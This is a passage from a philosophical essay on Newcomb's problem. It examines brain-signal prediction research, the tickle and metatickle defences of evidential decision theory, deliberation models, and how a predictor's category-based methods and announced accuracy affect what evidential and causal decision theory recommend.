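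So a computer can detect a real preparation to act and still predict wrongly if the person learns of the prediction in time and has a reason to defy it. A similar problem arises in driving. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describe a driving simulator in which 18 participants had to brake hard when the car ahead did. A system using brain and muscle signals could save an estimated 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. But they warn that a driver whose brain is preparing to brake may still decide to steer around the obstacle.

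### Random drift and its critics

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential is largely a by-product of how researchers measure it. In their model, brain activity fluctuates at random, with each value close to the one before, and a movement starts when the activity crosses a threshold. When a participant has no reason to move now rather than later, these fluctuations determine the timing. If researchers line up the recordings at each movement and average them, they get a smooth climb, because activity must rise to reach the threshold and the average leaves out rises that fell back without a movement.

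In a simplified version, activity goes up or down one step at a time with equal probability. The person moves if it reaches 10, and the urge passes if it falls to 0. From level *h*, the probability of reaching 10 first is *h*/10. A predictor who announces a movement when activity is at 5 will be right half the time. At 9, the predictor will be right 90% of the time, but the movement is probably very close. In this model, a better scanner would not make early predictions reliable, because the outcome depends on fluctuations that have not happened yet.

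Fried and colleagues' high accuracies look less impressive in this light. Every round they analysed ended in a press, so their program was never tested on a build-up that didn't lead to a press. They also explain their results with a threshold, but treat the build-up as an unconscious process that leads to the feeling of will. The two accounts agree about much of the data but differ over whether a decision has begun when the build-up begins.

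Random drift in a single signal is a better explanation of when someone moves than of which option they choose. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* uses a similar distinction to argue against Libet that, when two options seem equally good, the readiness potential might help to bring about a decision without settling which option the person picks. The left-or-right experiment by Soon and colleagues seems designed to rule this out, since its early patterns differed between the two buttons. The article argues that even those results give no good reason to think the outcome was determined in advance.

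A predictor can use even random fluctuations if they influence the choice. In the experiment described in *There Is No Free Won't*, participants decided whether to respond quickly or hold back, and their decisions depended partly on how prepared their motor cortex was just before the instruction to decide. A scanner could detect that state even if it arose by chance. By contrast, *Predict or classify* models the final veto as a switch that is statistically independent of the process leading up to it. If that is right, even a perfect measurement of that process would not help predict whether the person will cancel.

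### Choices with something at stake

If the readiness potential comes from random fluctuations that break ties, it should be absent when people have reasons for their choice. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, tested this with 18 participants who had already rated charities and causes. Each round showed two of them. In some blocks, participants chose which one would receive $1,000. In others, both received $500 whichever key the participants pressed. The screens and movements were the same, so the blocks differed only in whether the choice affected the donations.

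The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. Over the last second before the key press, the voltage fell significantly in 14 of the 18 participants when the choice was arbitrary and in 5 when it mattered. The evidence for a difference is strong, but the evidence that deliberate choices had no readiness potential at all is weaker, because the first analysis was inconclusive and a second, with a different baseline, gave only moderate support.

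Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds to make a deliberate choice and 1 second to make an arbitrary one. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time, rising to 99% when the ratings were far apart and falling to 83% when they were close. Their arbitrary choices matched the ratings 52% of the time, about chance level. Someone who had seen only the ratings could therefore have predicted most of the deliberate choices before the participant saw the pair.

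This suggests that the button experiments are a poor guide to reasoned choices. Their designers wanted people to have no reason for choosing one button over the other, and Soon and colleagues asked participants not to plan ahead. A person facing Newcomb's boxes has a lot of money at stake and two serious arguments to weigh. The donation experiment is closer to Newcomb's problem, but most of its participants probably knew which cause they preferred. Everyone in Newcomb's problem prefers more money, so a predictor would need to know which argument the person will find convincing. A questionnaire about preferences would not reveal that.

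### Slezak's device

The philosopher Peter Slezak has nonetheless proposed using the readiness potential to build a working version of Newcomb's problem, in order to show that the problem is incoherent. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005) describes electrodes that connect the player's scalp to a computer. When the signal for a choice appears, the computer fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, about 400 milliseconds before the player consciously decides. Slezak calls the wiring "a trivial matter", and *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013) describes the experiment as easy to carry out. In Slezak's view, the predictor only reflects the player's own decision, and the player is trying in vain to include a prediction of that decision in the reasoning that leads to it.

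Even if the wiring is easy, predicting the choice is hard. The early readiness potential indicates that a movement is coming, but not which hand will make it. A difference between the hands appears only about 400 milliseconds before movement. If players took one box with the left hand and both with the right, the computer would have a lead of about 200 milliseconds over the felt urge, half of what Slezak assumes. Schultze-Kraft's program detected only about half of all movements, even after training on many earlier presses by the same person. A Newcomb player should not have such a history, because Neal requires that nobody choose with future rounds in mind, which probably means that each person plays only once. If Maoz and colleagues are right, the readiness potential may also be absent when the choice matters.

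Neal's more basic objection is that less than half a second between the prediction and the choice leaves no time to deliberate, even if the device works perfectly. Neal calls the idea "ridiculous". Slezak could reply that the device would read the brain state that constitutes the decision, and so close most of the gap in which the player might decide differently. Slezak criticises Burgess's account for allowing such a gap by basing the prediction on an earlier brain state.

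But closing it changes the problem, because the player can now think for an hour before the computer takes its reading. Nearly all the deliberation then happens before the prediction, when CDT and EDT both favour settling on one box. The two theories would disagree only after the signal had appeared. If the signal starts 550 milliseconds before the movement and the point of no return comes 200 milliseconds before it, the player has 350 milliseconds to switch, and does not feel the urge to move until about the end of that time.

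Neal's objection therefore succeeds. A longer lead would bring back the conflict between the two theories, but it would also give the player time to change their mind. Of the recordings described here, only the brain scans gave a lead of several seconds, and their accuracy was about 60% for an inconsequential choice between two buttons.

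## When the agent notices the inclination that was read

If the predictor relied only on the agent's lean, an agent who notices that lean already has the evidence behind the prediction, and their choice gives no further evidence about it. EDT and CDT then give the same advice. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence of EDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the name with an agent who feels a tickle in the left little finger if the predictor has put the million in the box, and feels nothing otherwise. This agent can tell what the box contains without using their own choice as evidence.

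### What the lean tells the agent

Suppose half the population leans each way, the scanner reads 95% of leans correctly, and 80% of people act on their lean. By the earlier formula, accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. For an agent who has not noticed their own lean,

V(one box) = 0.77 × 1,000,000 = 770,000

V(both boxes) = 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 231,000.

EDT recommends one box. Now suppose the agent notices a lean towards one box and knows that the scanner measured it. The predictor wrote "one box" with probability 0.95. The agent may still keep to the lean or abandon it, but that depends on an hour of thinking that the scanner did not measure, so

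P(prediction | act, inclination) = P(prediction | inclination).

The opaque box is full with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does, and

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.95 × 1,001,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 951,000.

EDT now recommends taking both boxes, by the same $1,000 margin as CDT. For an agent who noticed a lean towards both boxes, the values would be $50,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. An agent who leans towards one box can expect $900,000 more than an agent who leans towards both, but once the agent has noticed its lean, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction.

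The inclination here screens off the act from the prediction, which means that once the agent knows the inclination, the act is no further evidence about what the predictor wrote. This holds even if the scanner makes mistakes, as this one does in 5% of cases, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to what the agent later chooses.

The tickle defence is perhaps easiest to accept in a medical case like Spohn's, but where a lesion instead of a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Nearly everyone agrees that Susan, who knows this and would enjoy smoking, should smoke. On a simple application of EDT, she shouldn't, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But if the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, Susan learns the bad news when she feels the craving, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Neal finds this "perhaps too clever" and suspects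 that people reach the right answer by thinking about causes, then add the defence afterwards to avoid appealing to them. He may be right about how people think, but that doesn't make the argument invalid.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Ellery Eells, who developed it, thought it defended EDT. According to Gallow, José Luis Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases people can get all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose. He concludes that these cases are not Newcomb problems, because he uses that name only for cases where EDT and CDT disagree. An agent who knows their inclination also fails to meet Neal's condition for the standard problem.

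### When the act becomes evidence again

The two theories agree only if the lean screens off the act almost completely. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, and *p*′ the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. The earlier condition for EDT to favour one box is then *p* − *p*′ > 0.001. If the box is even 0.2 percentage points more likely to be full when the agent takes one box, EDT goes back to recommending one box.

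This can happen if the agent misjudges the lean. Imagine 1,000 people who all feel that they lean towards taking only one box. For 100 of them, the feeling is wrong because their brains are in the state that normally leads people to take both boxes. As before, 80% of people act on their real lean.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Really lean towards one box | 720 | 180 |
| Really lean towards both boxes | 20 | 80 |

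With the 95% scanner, the opaque box is full for 685 of the 740 people who take one box (92.6%) and for 175 of the 260 who take both (67.3%). Taking one box is evidence that the agent judged the lean correctly, and therefore that the box contains the million. EDT values one box at about 925,700 and both at about 674,100. At these rates, EDT would favour one box even if only three people in 10,000 misjudged their lean, and it is hard to believe that anyone knows their own mind better than that. If people acted on the lean they felt, whatever the scanner detected, the misjudgements would not make their choice evidence about what is in the box.

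The predictor may also read something the agent cannot feel. In an earlier example, 600 people leaned towards one box and 420 of them kept to it. Suppose 400 of the 600 are steady and 200 are ready to reconsider, and the scanner can detect each person's steadiness as well as their lean. The predictor writes "one box" for the steady people and "both boxes" for the rest.

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Opaque box |
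|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 380 | 20 | Full |
| Ready to reconsider | 40 | 160 | Empty |
| Total | 420 | 180 | |

All 600 people know that they lean towards one box, but their choice is still evidence about whether the box holds the million. Of the 420 who take one box, 380 find the million (90.5%), compared with 20 of the 180 who take both (11.1%). Under EDT, the expected value is about 904,800 for taking one box and about 112,100 for taking both. If the predictor had read only the lean, all 600 would have found a full box, and taking both would have had the higher expected value for each of them.

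An agent who also knew the trait would be back in the earlier position, where a steady person would expect a full box and a wavering person an empty one, whatever they did. The tickle defence therefore requires the agent to know everything that the predictor used and that still affects the choice, so noticing the lean is enough only when the predictor used nothing else.

### Metatickles

Huttegger and Khan both trace the fuller version of the defence to Eells, who argued that a rational agent always has the knowledge required. A sophisticated agent can know their own beliefs and desires even if there is no tickle to feel. Eells called a proposition describing those beliefs and desires a metatickle. He assumed that some feature of the agent causes both the choice and the prediction, and that in a rational person this feature can influence the choice only through beliefs and desires.

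Let *T* be the metatickle, *C* the common cause, *A* the act and *S* the state of the box. Khan's derivation runs as follows:

1. Given the agent's beliefs and desires, the common cause makes no further difference to the act: P(*A* | *T*, *C*) = P(*A* | *T*, not-*C*).
2. Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so the act is no evidence about the common cause: P(*C* | *T*, *A*) = P(*C* | *T*, not-*A*).
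3. The act was evidence about the box only because of the common cause, so P(*S* | *A*, *T*) = P(*S* | *T*).

In Newcomb's problem, the first step is the doubtful one, because people share the relevant beliefs and desires but probably differ in how they reason. Eells thought that the common cause could not affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this would be true only if everyone involved had worked out which decision theory is correct, and that decades of debate show that careful people make lasting mistakes about it.

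Neal retells the smoking story so that everyone wants to smoke, everyone knows the facts, and the lesion works by inclining people towards the reasoning that CDT recommends. A craving is therefore no evidence of the lesion, and the decision to smoke is the first evidence that someone has it. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher sympathetic to EDT, had called such a lesion absurd. He argued that if it causes smoking, it should also do so in people who have never heard of the correlation, and for them CDT and EDT don't disagree. Neal answers that one can just as well imagine a world in which everybody has heard of it. He would still advise Susan to smoke, but on causal grounds.

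Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* set out the standard form of EDT, defended it by arguing that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and that someone who knows these learns nothing more from the act. This defense doesn't mention a common cause. In the later chapter *Decision*, he describes Newcomb problems as cases in which you see your acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions you would promote or prevent if you could.

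For a time, Jeffrey also proposed changing the rule so that the agent should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best assuming the agent has decided on it. Suppose you have decided to take one box. The predictor has then probably written "one box", and if carrying out the decision tells you nothing more about the prediction, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act.

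Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, reports that Jeffrey had given up this rule by 1983 because of an example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If something stopped one of them from carrying out a decision, it would probably stop the other too, so each prisoner's act remains evidence about the other's even after both have decided. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem would be a predictor who foresees these slips, or failures to carry out a decision, as well as the decisions themselves. Sobel doubts that the example is realistic, because changes of mind don't count as slips and a stroke is unlikely to affect both prisoners at once. But Sobel thinks the case only needs to be possible.

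### Updating on each new inclination

Agents may learn about themselves gradually. In the process Eells described in 1984, an agent calculates the value of each act, leans towards the better one, takes this lean into account, and calculates again until nothing changes. Eells argued that by then the acts are no longer evidence about anything they don't cause.

If the scanner recorded only the agent's inclination at nine o'clock, and the agent remembers it, a different inclination at half past nine reveals nothing more about the prediction. But if the predictor read something lasting, such as the agent's habits of reasoning, each new inclination may reveal more about the prediction.

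Brian Skyrms modeled this process mathematically and found that it can get stuck. Let *x* be the agent's probability for taking both boxes, assuming that agents can have such probabilities while they deliberate. *x* rises when taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, falls when taking one does, and stays the same when the two are equal. Skyrms also assumed that the gap *p* − *p*′ shrinks to zero as *x* approaches 0 or 1, because an agent who is nearly certain what they will do learns little from doing it.

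For example, let the gap be 3.6 × *x* × (1 − *x*). When the agent is undecided at *x* = 0.5, the gap is 0.9, so taking one box looks far better and *x* falls. When *x* reaches about 0.00028, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts are equally good. If *x* fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and *x* would rise again. The agent therefore stays there, almost sure of taking one box but, in a phrase of Skyrms's that Huttegger quotes, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent who starts with *x* above about 0.9997 becomes certain of taking both. CDT rules out taking one box, so the two theories still disagree.

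Eells replied with a model in which agents also feel some urgency to decide, and this urgency moves them out of such indecision. Huttegger objects that how much someone hurries or procrastinates is not part of EDT, so Eells was in effect proposing a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency should lead agents to take both boxes when they are already almost sure of taking only one.

### Huttegger's repair

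Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for *x* but rejects the link between the gap and the agent's certainty, because people can learn about their own attitudes while still undecided. In the new model, *p* and *p*′ are separate quantities that move towards each other during deliberation, whatever the value of *x*. If *p* is larger, it falls while *p*′ rises, and once the two are equal they stay equal.

Suppose the gap starts at 0.9 and each round of reflection halves it. At first, taking one box looks better by 899,000, and the agent leans further towards it. After nine rounds, the gap is about 0.0018 and taking one box still looks better. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.0009 and taking both looks better. From then on *x* rises, and the agent eventually becomes certain of taking both boxes. Skyrms's agent stops thinking when the two acts are tied. Huttegger asks why a rational agent should stop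 there, when the act and the prediction are still correlated and there may be more to learn. A little more reflection breaks the tie in favour of taking both boxes.

The agent has to reflect for long enough. Someone who ran out of time after five rounds would still value taking one box about 27,000 more than taking both, and would take one. Huttegger treats deliberation as an idealised process that uses up no resources, to compare the best versions of the two theories.

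A more serious limitation is that the model assumes reflection closes the gap. It shows only that an agent whose reflection has this effect will not get stuck on the way. Huttegger accepts that reflection may not have this effect, for instance if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. The gap doesn't have to close completely, but it has to become small enough for taking both boxes to look better.

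David Lewis made a similar objection to Eells. Lewis agreed that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such people may be influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that CDT also makes demands that real people may not meet, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship. And if agents can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about those beliefs, so self-knowledge need not mean being able to put everything into words.

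Huttegger therefore limits the result to agents who act with "integrity", which means that their choice depends only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they regard as correct. An agent who expects hidden factors to influence the choice is partly an observer of their own behaviour. That description seems right, but the restriction excludes many of the people for whom Newcomb's problem is hard. The 600 people in the earlier table need not be confused or irrational to be unsure whether they are steady, which the predictor knows. If that trait affects their choice in ways they cannot detect by reflection, they lack integrity in Huttegger's sense, but they still have to choose, and under EDT they should take one box.

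Even complete screening off is not always enough. In Sobel's Popcorn Problem, you are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure it has sold out. You also believe that whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes a signal too brief to notice, and that you almost certainly won't go to buy any unless the signal influences you. Going would therefore be a strong sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As you take this recommendation into account, you become more confident that you will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the end, you are nearly sure of both, and whether you go or stay gives you no further evidence about the popcorn. Sobel thinks the only sensible choice was to stay in your seat, since you began nearly sure that there was nothing to buy.

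You might reply that your own calculations moved you, rather than a signal, and that would be a reason to stop trusting the correlation. The example still shows why Newcomb's problem favours the tickle defence. Taking both boxes is better whether the opaque box is full or empty, so once the act is no longer evidence, it doesn't matter how likely the million is. In the Popcorn Problem, the right choice depends on the probability the agent ends up with, and deliberation can distort that probability. The same is true of Death in Damascus, where Khan finds that Huttegger's method does not reliably make the two theories agree.

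### What Shafir and Tversky's participants believed

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky discussed a version of Newcomb's problem that they had given to 40 people. According to Neal, participants had just answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas when the experimenters told them that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their preferences throughout the session and predicted their next choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of earlier participants who chose only Box B had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who chose both boxes.

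On these figures, EDT values Box B alone at 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and both boxes at 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5. Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took only Box B and 14 took both. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the people who took one box and 71% of those who took both. Neal thinks these rates are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

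Shafir and Tversky attribute the one-box choices to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the prediction without actually believing that it can. Later results suggest that such choices depend heavily on how researchers present the problem. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two studies in which a game show host offered participants $1,000, and a machine had already paid them a million if it predicted that they would refuse. In the first, 84 of 99 people refused the money, the equivalent of taking one box, but in the second, 61 of 92 took it. The second version stated that the machine had collected its information before the show. It also included questions about what participants would receive if the prediction was wrong, while the first had questions only about correct predictions. The researchers suspect that the questions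 about wrong predictions caused most of the difference, but they had also switched recruitment websites, and both studies excluded over 70% of participants.

Ahmed instead suggests that participants in the 1992 experiment thought the program worked by identifying what caused their initial inclinations. If so, they could notice which way they were leaning, and their choice would give them no further evidence about what was in Box B. Both EDT and CDT would then imply that they should take both boxes, and the experiment would not have been a genuine Newcomb problem.

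Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think that participants believed it. The instructions mentioned an analysis of preferences over the whole session, which might equally have picked up habits of reasoning. The claimed success rates fit either view. A program that read only first inclinations, but read them perfectly, could be right 83 to 92% of the time if that share of people kept to them. It is quite possible that they would when little is at stake and nobody thinks for long. The whole session took about 40 minutes, and the points in the final question were worth around a dollar. If Ahmed is right, the 26 people who took only Box B went against both theories, and their choices are no evidence that people reason as EDT recommends. But if they thought that the program had found something in their answers that they couldn't see in themselves, EDT would have recommended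 the choice they made.

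## What the agent may know about the predictor's method

A predictor can use statistics about groups instead of the agent's early inclination. Neal describes one who sorts people into categories, looks up how often earlier people in each category took one box, and predicts accordingly. One category might contain North Americans who have never taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 centimetres and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These traits need not cause anyone's choice. Height probably has little effect on how people reason about boxes, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men. The method works as long as people in some categories take one box more often than people in others.

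### Why the predictor must randomise

Neal's simplest example has two categories. The large one contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The small one contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. For 1,000 people, that gives:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Small category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
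| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious rule is to predict whatever most people in the category do. The predictor is then right about 870 people, but it is right less often about those who take one box (110 of 150, or 73.3%) than about those who take both (760 of 850, or 89.4%).

To make the two accuracies equal, the predictor has to write "one box" more often. Everyone in the small category already gets that prediction, so the extra ones must go to people in the large category, chosen at random. Let *s* be the share of the large category who get it. Then

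accuracy for people who take one box = (110 + 40 × *s*) / 150

accuracy for people who take both = 760 × (1 − *s*) / 850.

The two accuracies are equal, at 0.770, when *s* is about 0.139. A predictor that uses only these two categories cannot exceed that accuracy for both groups at once.

The predictor is now right about 770 people instead of 870. Being equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers can also require predicting "one box" for people who will probably take both. In another of Neal's examples, 10% of people belong to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. Under this condition, the predictor does best by predicting "one box" for 94% of that category.

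### The condition on what the agent knows

An outside observer who has only the records should give the prediction a probability of 0.770 of being correct, whichever act a person performs. The agent knows much more, such as whether they live in Paris, have a headache, or feel an initial inclination towards one box. Neal's condition, stated earlier as a formula, requires that none of this extra knowledge change the agent's probability, given the act, that the prediction is correct.

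Newcomb's problem needs this condition because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. If agents know something that makes them a special case, they can't simply assume that the predictor's track record applies to them, and the usual EDT argument for taking one box fails. Neal adds that the condition is easier to believe when the predictor is extremely accurate. You might suspect that you are among the tenth of people a 90% accurate predictor gets wrong, but it is hard to believe that you are an exception when the predictor is 99.99% accurate.

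Requiring that the agent trust the predictor overall would not be enough. Suppose everyone chooses using a random device, which selects one box with probability 0.8 for half the population and 0.2 for the other half. The predictor can tell which device each person has, and is right 80% of the time. Someone with the 0.8 device can agree that the prediction has an 80% chance of being correct. But they also know that the predictor wrote "one box", so the prediction is certainly right if they take one box and certainly wrong if they take both. People who notice a lean that the scanner has read without error are in the same position.

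### Knowing one's own category

The same thing happens in the category model if agents know the categories, which one they belong to, and how often the predictor writes "one box" for that category. For someone in the large category, the opaque box is full with probability 0.139 whatever they do, so EDT values taking one box at $139,000 and taking both at $140,000. Someone in the small category knows that the opaque box is full, so the values are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

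Now suppose that agents know all the figures but not their own category. Of the 150 people who take one box, 110 are in the small category, so taking one box is evidence of belonging to it. The probability that the box is full is

(110 + 40 × 0.139) / 150 ≈ 0.770 for an agent who takes one box

(90 + 760 × 0.139) / 850 ≈ 0.230 for an agent who takes both.

EDT now recommends taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $770,000, against $231,000 for taking both. Neal shows that this kind of ignorance always preserves the problem, however much the agent knows about how large the categories are and how their members choose. Such ignorance is implausible if the predictor sorts people by age or height, but quite plausible if it sorts them by brain volume or gene variants.

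EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes to people who know which category they are in, whether large or small, but taking one box to people who don't know. The philosopher John Pollock used a similar case to argue for taking both boxes. In his case, the predictor relies on a gene, and you can take a test to learn which variant you have. Pollock argued that if you would take both boxes after either result, you should take both without the test. Neal agrees. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because your act is a symptom of what is in the box only until you see the result. Anyone who assumes that this change is irrelevant is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

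Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument relies on an assumption that a follower of EDT would deny. But this reply has the uncomfortable consequence that the agent takes one box only because they lack information that, whatever it turned out to be, would lead them to take both.

### The philosophy student

Viger and colleagues introduce their case for taking one box with a game show. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins a million. The second tells the host that Cassandra asked only about her being a graduate student in philosophy. Her classmates scoff at the parent for leaving $1,000 behind. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. As she leaves, she mutters that it was a good thing she took both, or she would have got nothing.

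Neal points out that the student is right, though the story seems to make fun of her. She knows that Cassandra had only the student's field of study to go on, and she can tell from her classmates' scorn what philosophy students usually do. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Taking only that box would not be evidence that it contains money, so she should take the $1,000 according to both EDT and CDT.

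Viger and colleagues hold that players need not know how the predictor succeeds, as long as they know the success is no accident. That may be enough for a player who knows nothing else. But this player also knows the method, so her choice gives her almost no further evidence about the prediction.

Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and has not heard her classmates' opinions. If she thinks of herself as a typical philosophy student, her choice is evidence of what such students do, and so of what Cassandra wrote. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without reliably predicting what former intelligence officers do.

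### Knowing the category but not its habits

Many people would know which category they are in without knowing how its members usually choose. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that when he first heard of Newcomb's problem, he wrongly assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes.

Neal calculates what such a person should believe. At first, they regard every possible rate of one-boxing in each category as equally likely. When they learn that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7, they rule out any combination of rates that would make this accuracy impossible. They then treat their own act as one more piece of evidence about their category, and work out how likely the prediction is to be correct. The results depend on the sizes of the two categories:

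| Sizes of the categories | Agent in the larger | Agent in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

Each accuracy figure applies whether the agent takes one box or both. When the categories are the same size, the agent has no information that distinguishes them, so knowing their own category doesn't help. When the sizes differ, the overall accuracy depends mostly on the larger category, and an agent in the smaller one has less reason to think that accuracy applies to them. The figures still average 0.7 when weighted by category size.

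The values 0.717 and 0.631 strictly violate Neal's condition, though he allows small departures from *R*. EDT still recommends taking one box at either value. At 0.631, the expected value of taking one box is $631,000, and that of taking both is $370,000.

Neal's most extreme example starts from different beliefs. The agent belongs to a category containing 20% of people, and thinks one-boxing is uncommon in general but less so in that category, so it has some reason to guess that the predictor wrote "one box". The prediction is then correct with probability 0.769 if the agent takes one box, but only 0.287 if the agent takes both. The sum is 1.056, still above the 1.001 required for EDT to favour one box. Neal's condition is therefore stricter than necessary for EDT and CDT to disagree. They can still disagree when the agent knows quite a lot about the method and even has some reason to guess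 the prediction.

### An accuracy that survives its announcement

The calculations so far treat the share of people who take one box as fixed, but it probably depends on how accurate people think the predictor is. A follower of EDT takes one box on hearing that the accuracy is 0.7, but takes both on hearing that it is 0.5. So if the predictor measures people's choices and then announces its accuracy, the announcement may change their choices and make the announced accuracy wrong.

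An announced accuracy is self-consistent if the predictor can achieve it among people who believe it. Neal's solution is to find such an accuracy by trial and error, with some deception. The predictor recruits people and falsely convinces them that its accuracy is 0.7, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants. It then watches what the recruits do with real boxes. If their choices would allow an accuracy of 0.7, the predictor can start making real predictions, and the claim is true for later participants. If not, the predictor tries a lower figure on new people.

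For example, suppose there are two categories of equal size, sceptics and believers. Sceptics always take both boxes. The share of believers who take one box rises steadily with the announced accuracy, from nobody at 0.5 to everyone at 1.

| Announced accuracy | Believers who take one box | Best equal accuracy the predictor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.86 |

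The predictor can truthfully announce an accuracy of 0.75, but not 0.90. Announcing 0.60 would understate its accuracy, though the predictor can make that figure true by sometimes tossing a coin instead of using the categories. Any figure from 0.5 to 0.75 can therefore be true once announced, and the only higher figure that can is 1.

Neal admits that the search could fail. People told that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that allows only 0.65, people told 0.65 might allow only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely because, although people who doubt the predictor may be more inclined to take both boxes, there is little reason to think they become less predictable. The invented example fits this view, since the predictor can reach 0.69 even when only 20% of believers take one box, because everyone who takes one box is a believer.

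Shafir and Tversky announced success rates well above what their rule later achieved. Neal thinks they might have found a self-consistent accuracy well above 0.5 by repeating the experiment with adjusted figures.

People also respond to who or what makes the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) offered participants a guaranteed $1 and a second box that might hold $3, without telling them how accurate the predictor was. When participants thought an AI had predicted their choice, 41% took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined its contents. In a larger study, the figures were 42 to 45% for the AI and 15% for a random process. In hypothetical everyday decisions, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 37% of the time when the predictor was a human expert and 27% when it was an AI.

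Participants in the larger study guessed that the AI was about 62% accurate, and those who took one box did not guess significantly higher than those who took both. Under EDT, these payoffs justify taking one box only if the accuracy is above 66.7%, which is higher than the average guess. A predictor looking for a self-consistent accuracy would therefore have to describe the method the same way throughout, since a new description could change people's choices even if the announced accuracy stayed the same. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests one reason why descriptions matter. In a 1979 experiment, 17 of 19 participants took one box, but they may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction.

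Some methods are also easier to defeat than others once people know about them. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports 73% accuracy in predicting people's decisions using their mouse movements. Someone who knew about this method could move the mouse differently, but they couldn't change their birthplace if the predictor relied on that instead.

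### What private knowledge does to the model

Real participants know many things about themselves that the predictor doesn't. Neal represents this with a second set of categories that only the agent can use, such as whether they have read Nozick's paper or have developed a headache while thinking. Suppose the predictor's two categories are equal in size, the stated accuracy is 0.7, and 80% of people share some private trait. Someone with the trait should then assign a probability of about 0.735 to the prediction being correct, and someone without it about 0.562. People who know they are unusual therefore have reason to doubt that the predictor's records are a good guide to their own choice, although EDT still recommends taking one box even at 0.562.

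An inclination that the agent feels can make more difference, even though this predictor never measures it. Suppose the 1,000 people in the first table don't know their own category, and everyone who takes one box leaned that way from the start. Suppose also that in both categories, five out of eight people who lean towards one box go on to take it. Then 64 people in the large category lean towards one box and 40 of them take it, while in the small category 176 lean that way and 110 do so.

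Anyone who notices a lean towards one box can infer that they are probably in the small category, and that the opaque box is full with probability 0.770. They learn nothing more from keeping to the lean, because people in both categories do so equally often. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, for an expected $771,000 rather than $770,000. This is the tickle defence again, but here the lean is only a clue to the category that the predictor used.

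The result changes if people in one category change their minds more often than people in the other. Suppose that 160 people in the large category lean towards one box and 40 keep to it, while 125 people in the small category lean that way and 110 keep to it. The opaque box is full for 77% of the people who keep to the lean and for 23% of those who abandon it, so EDT recommends one box. So whether someone who notices a lean still faces Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor's categories differ in how often people change their minds, as well as in how they first lean.

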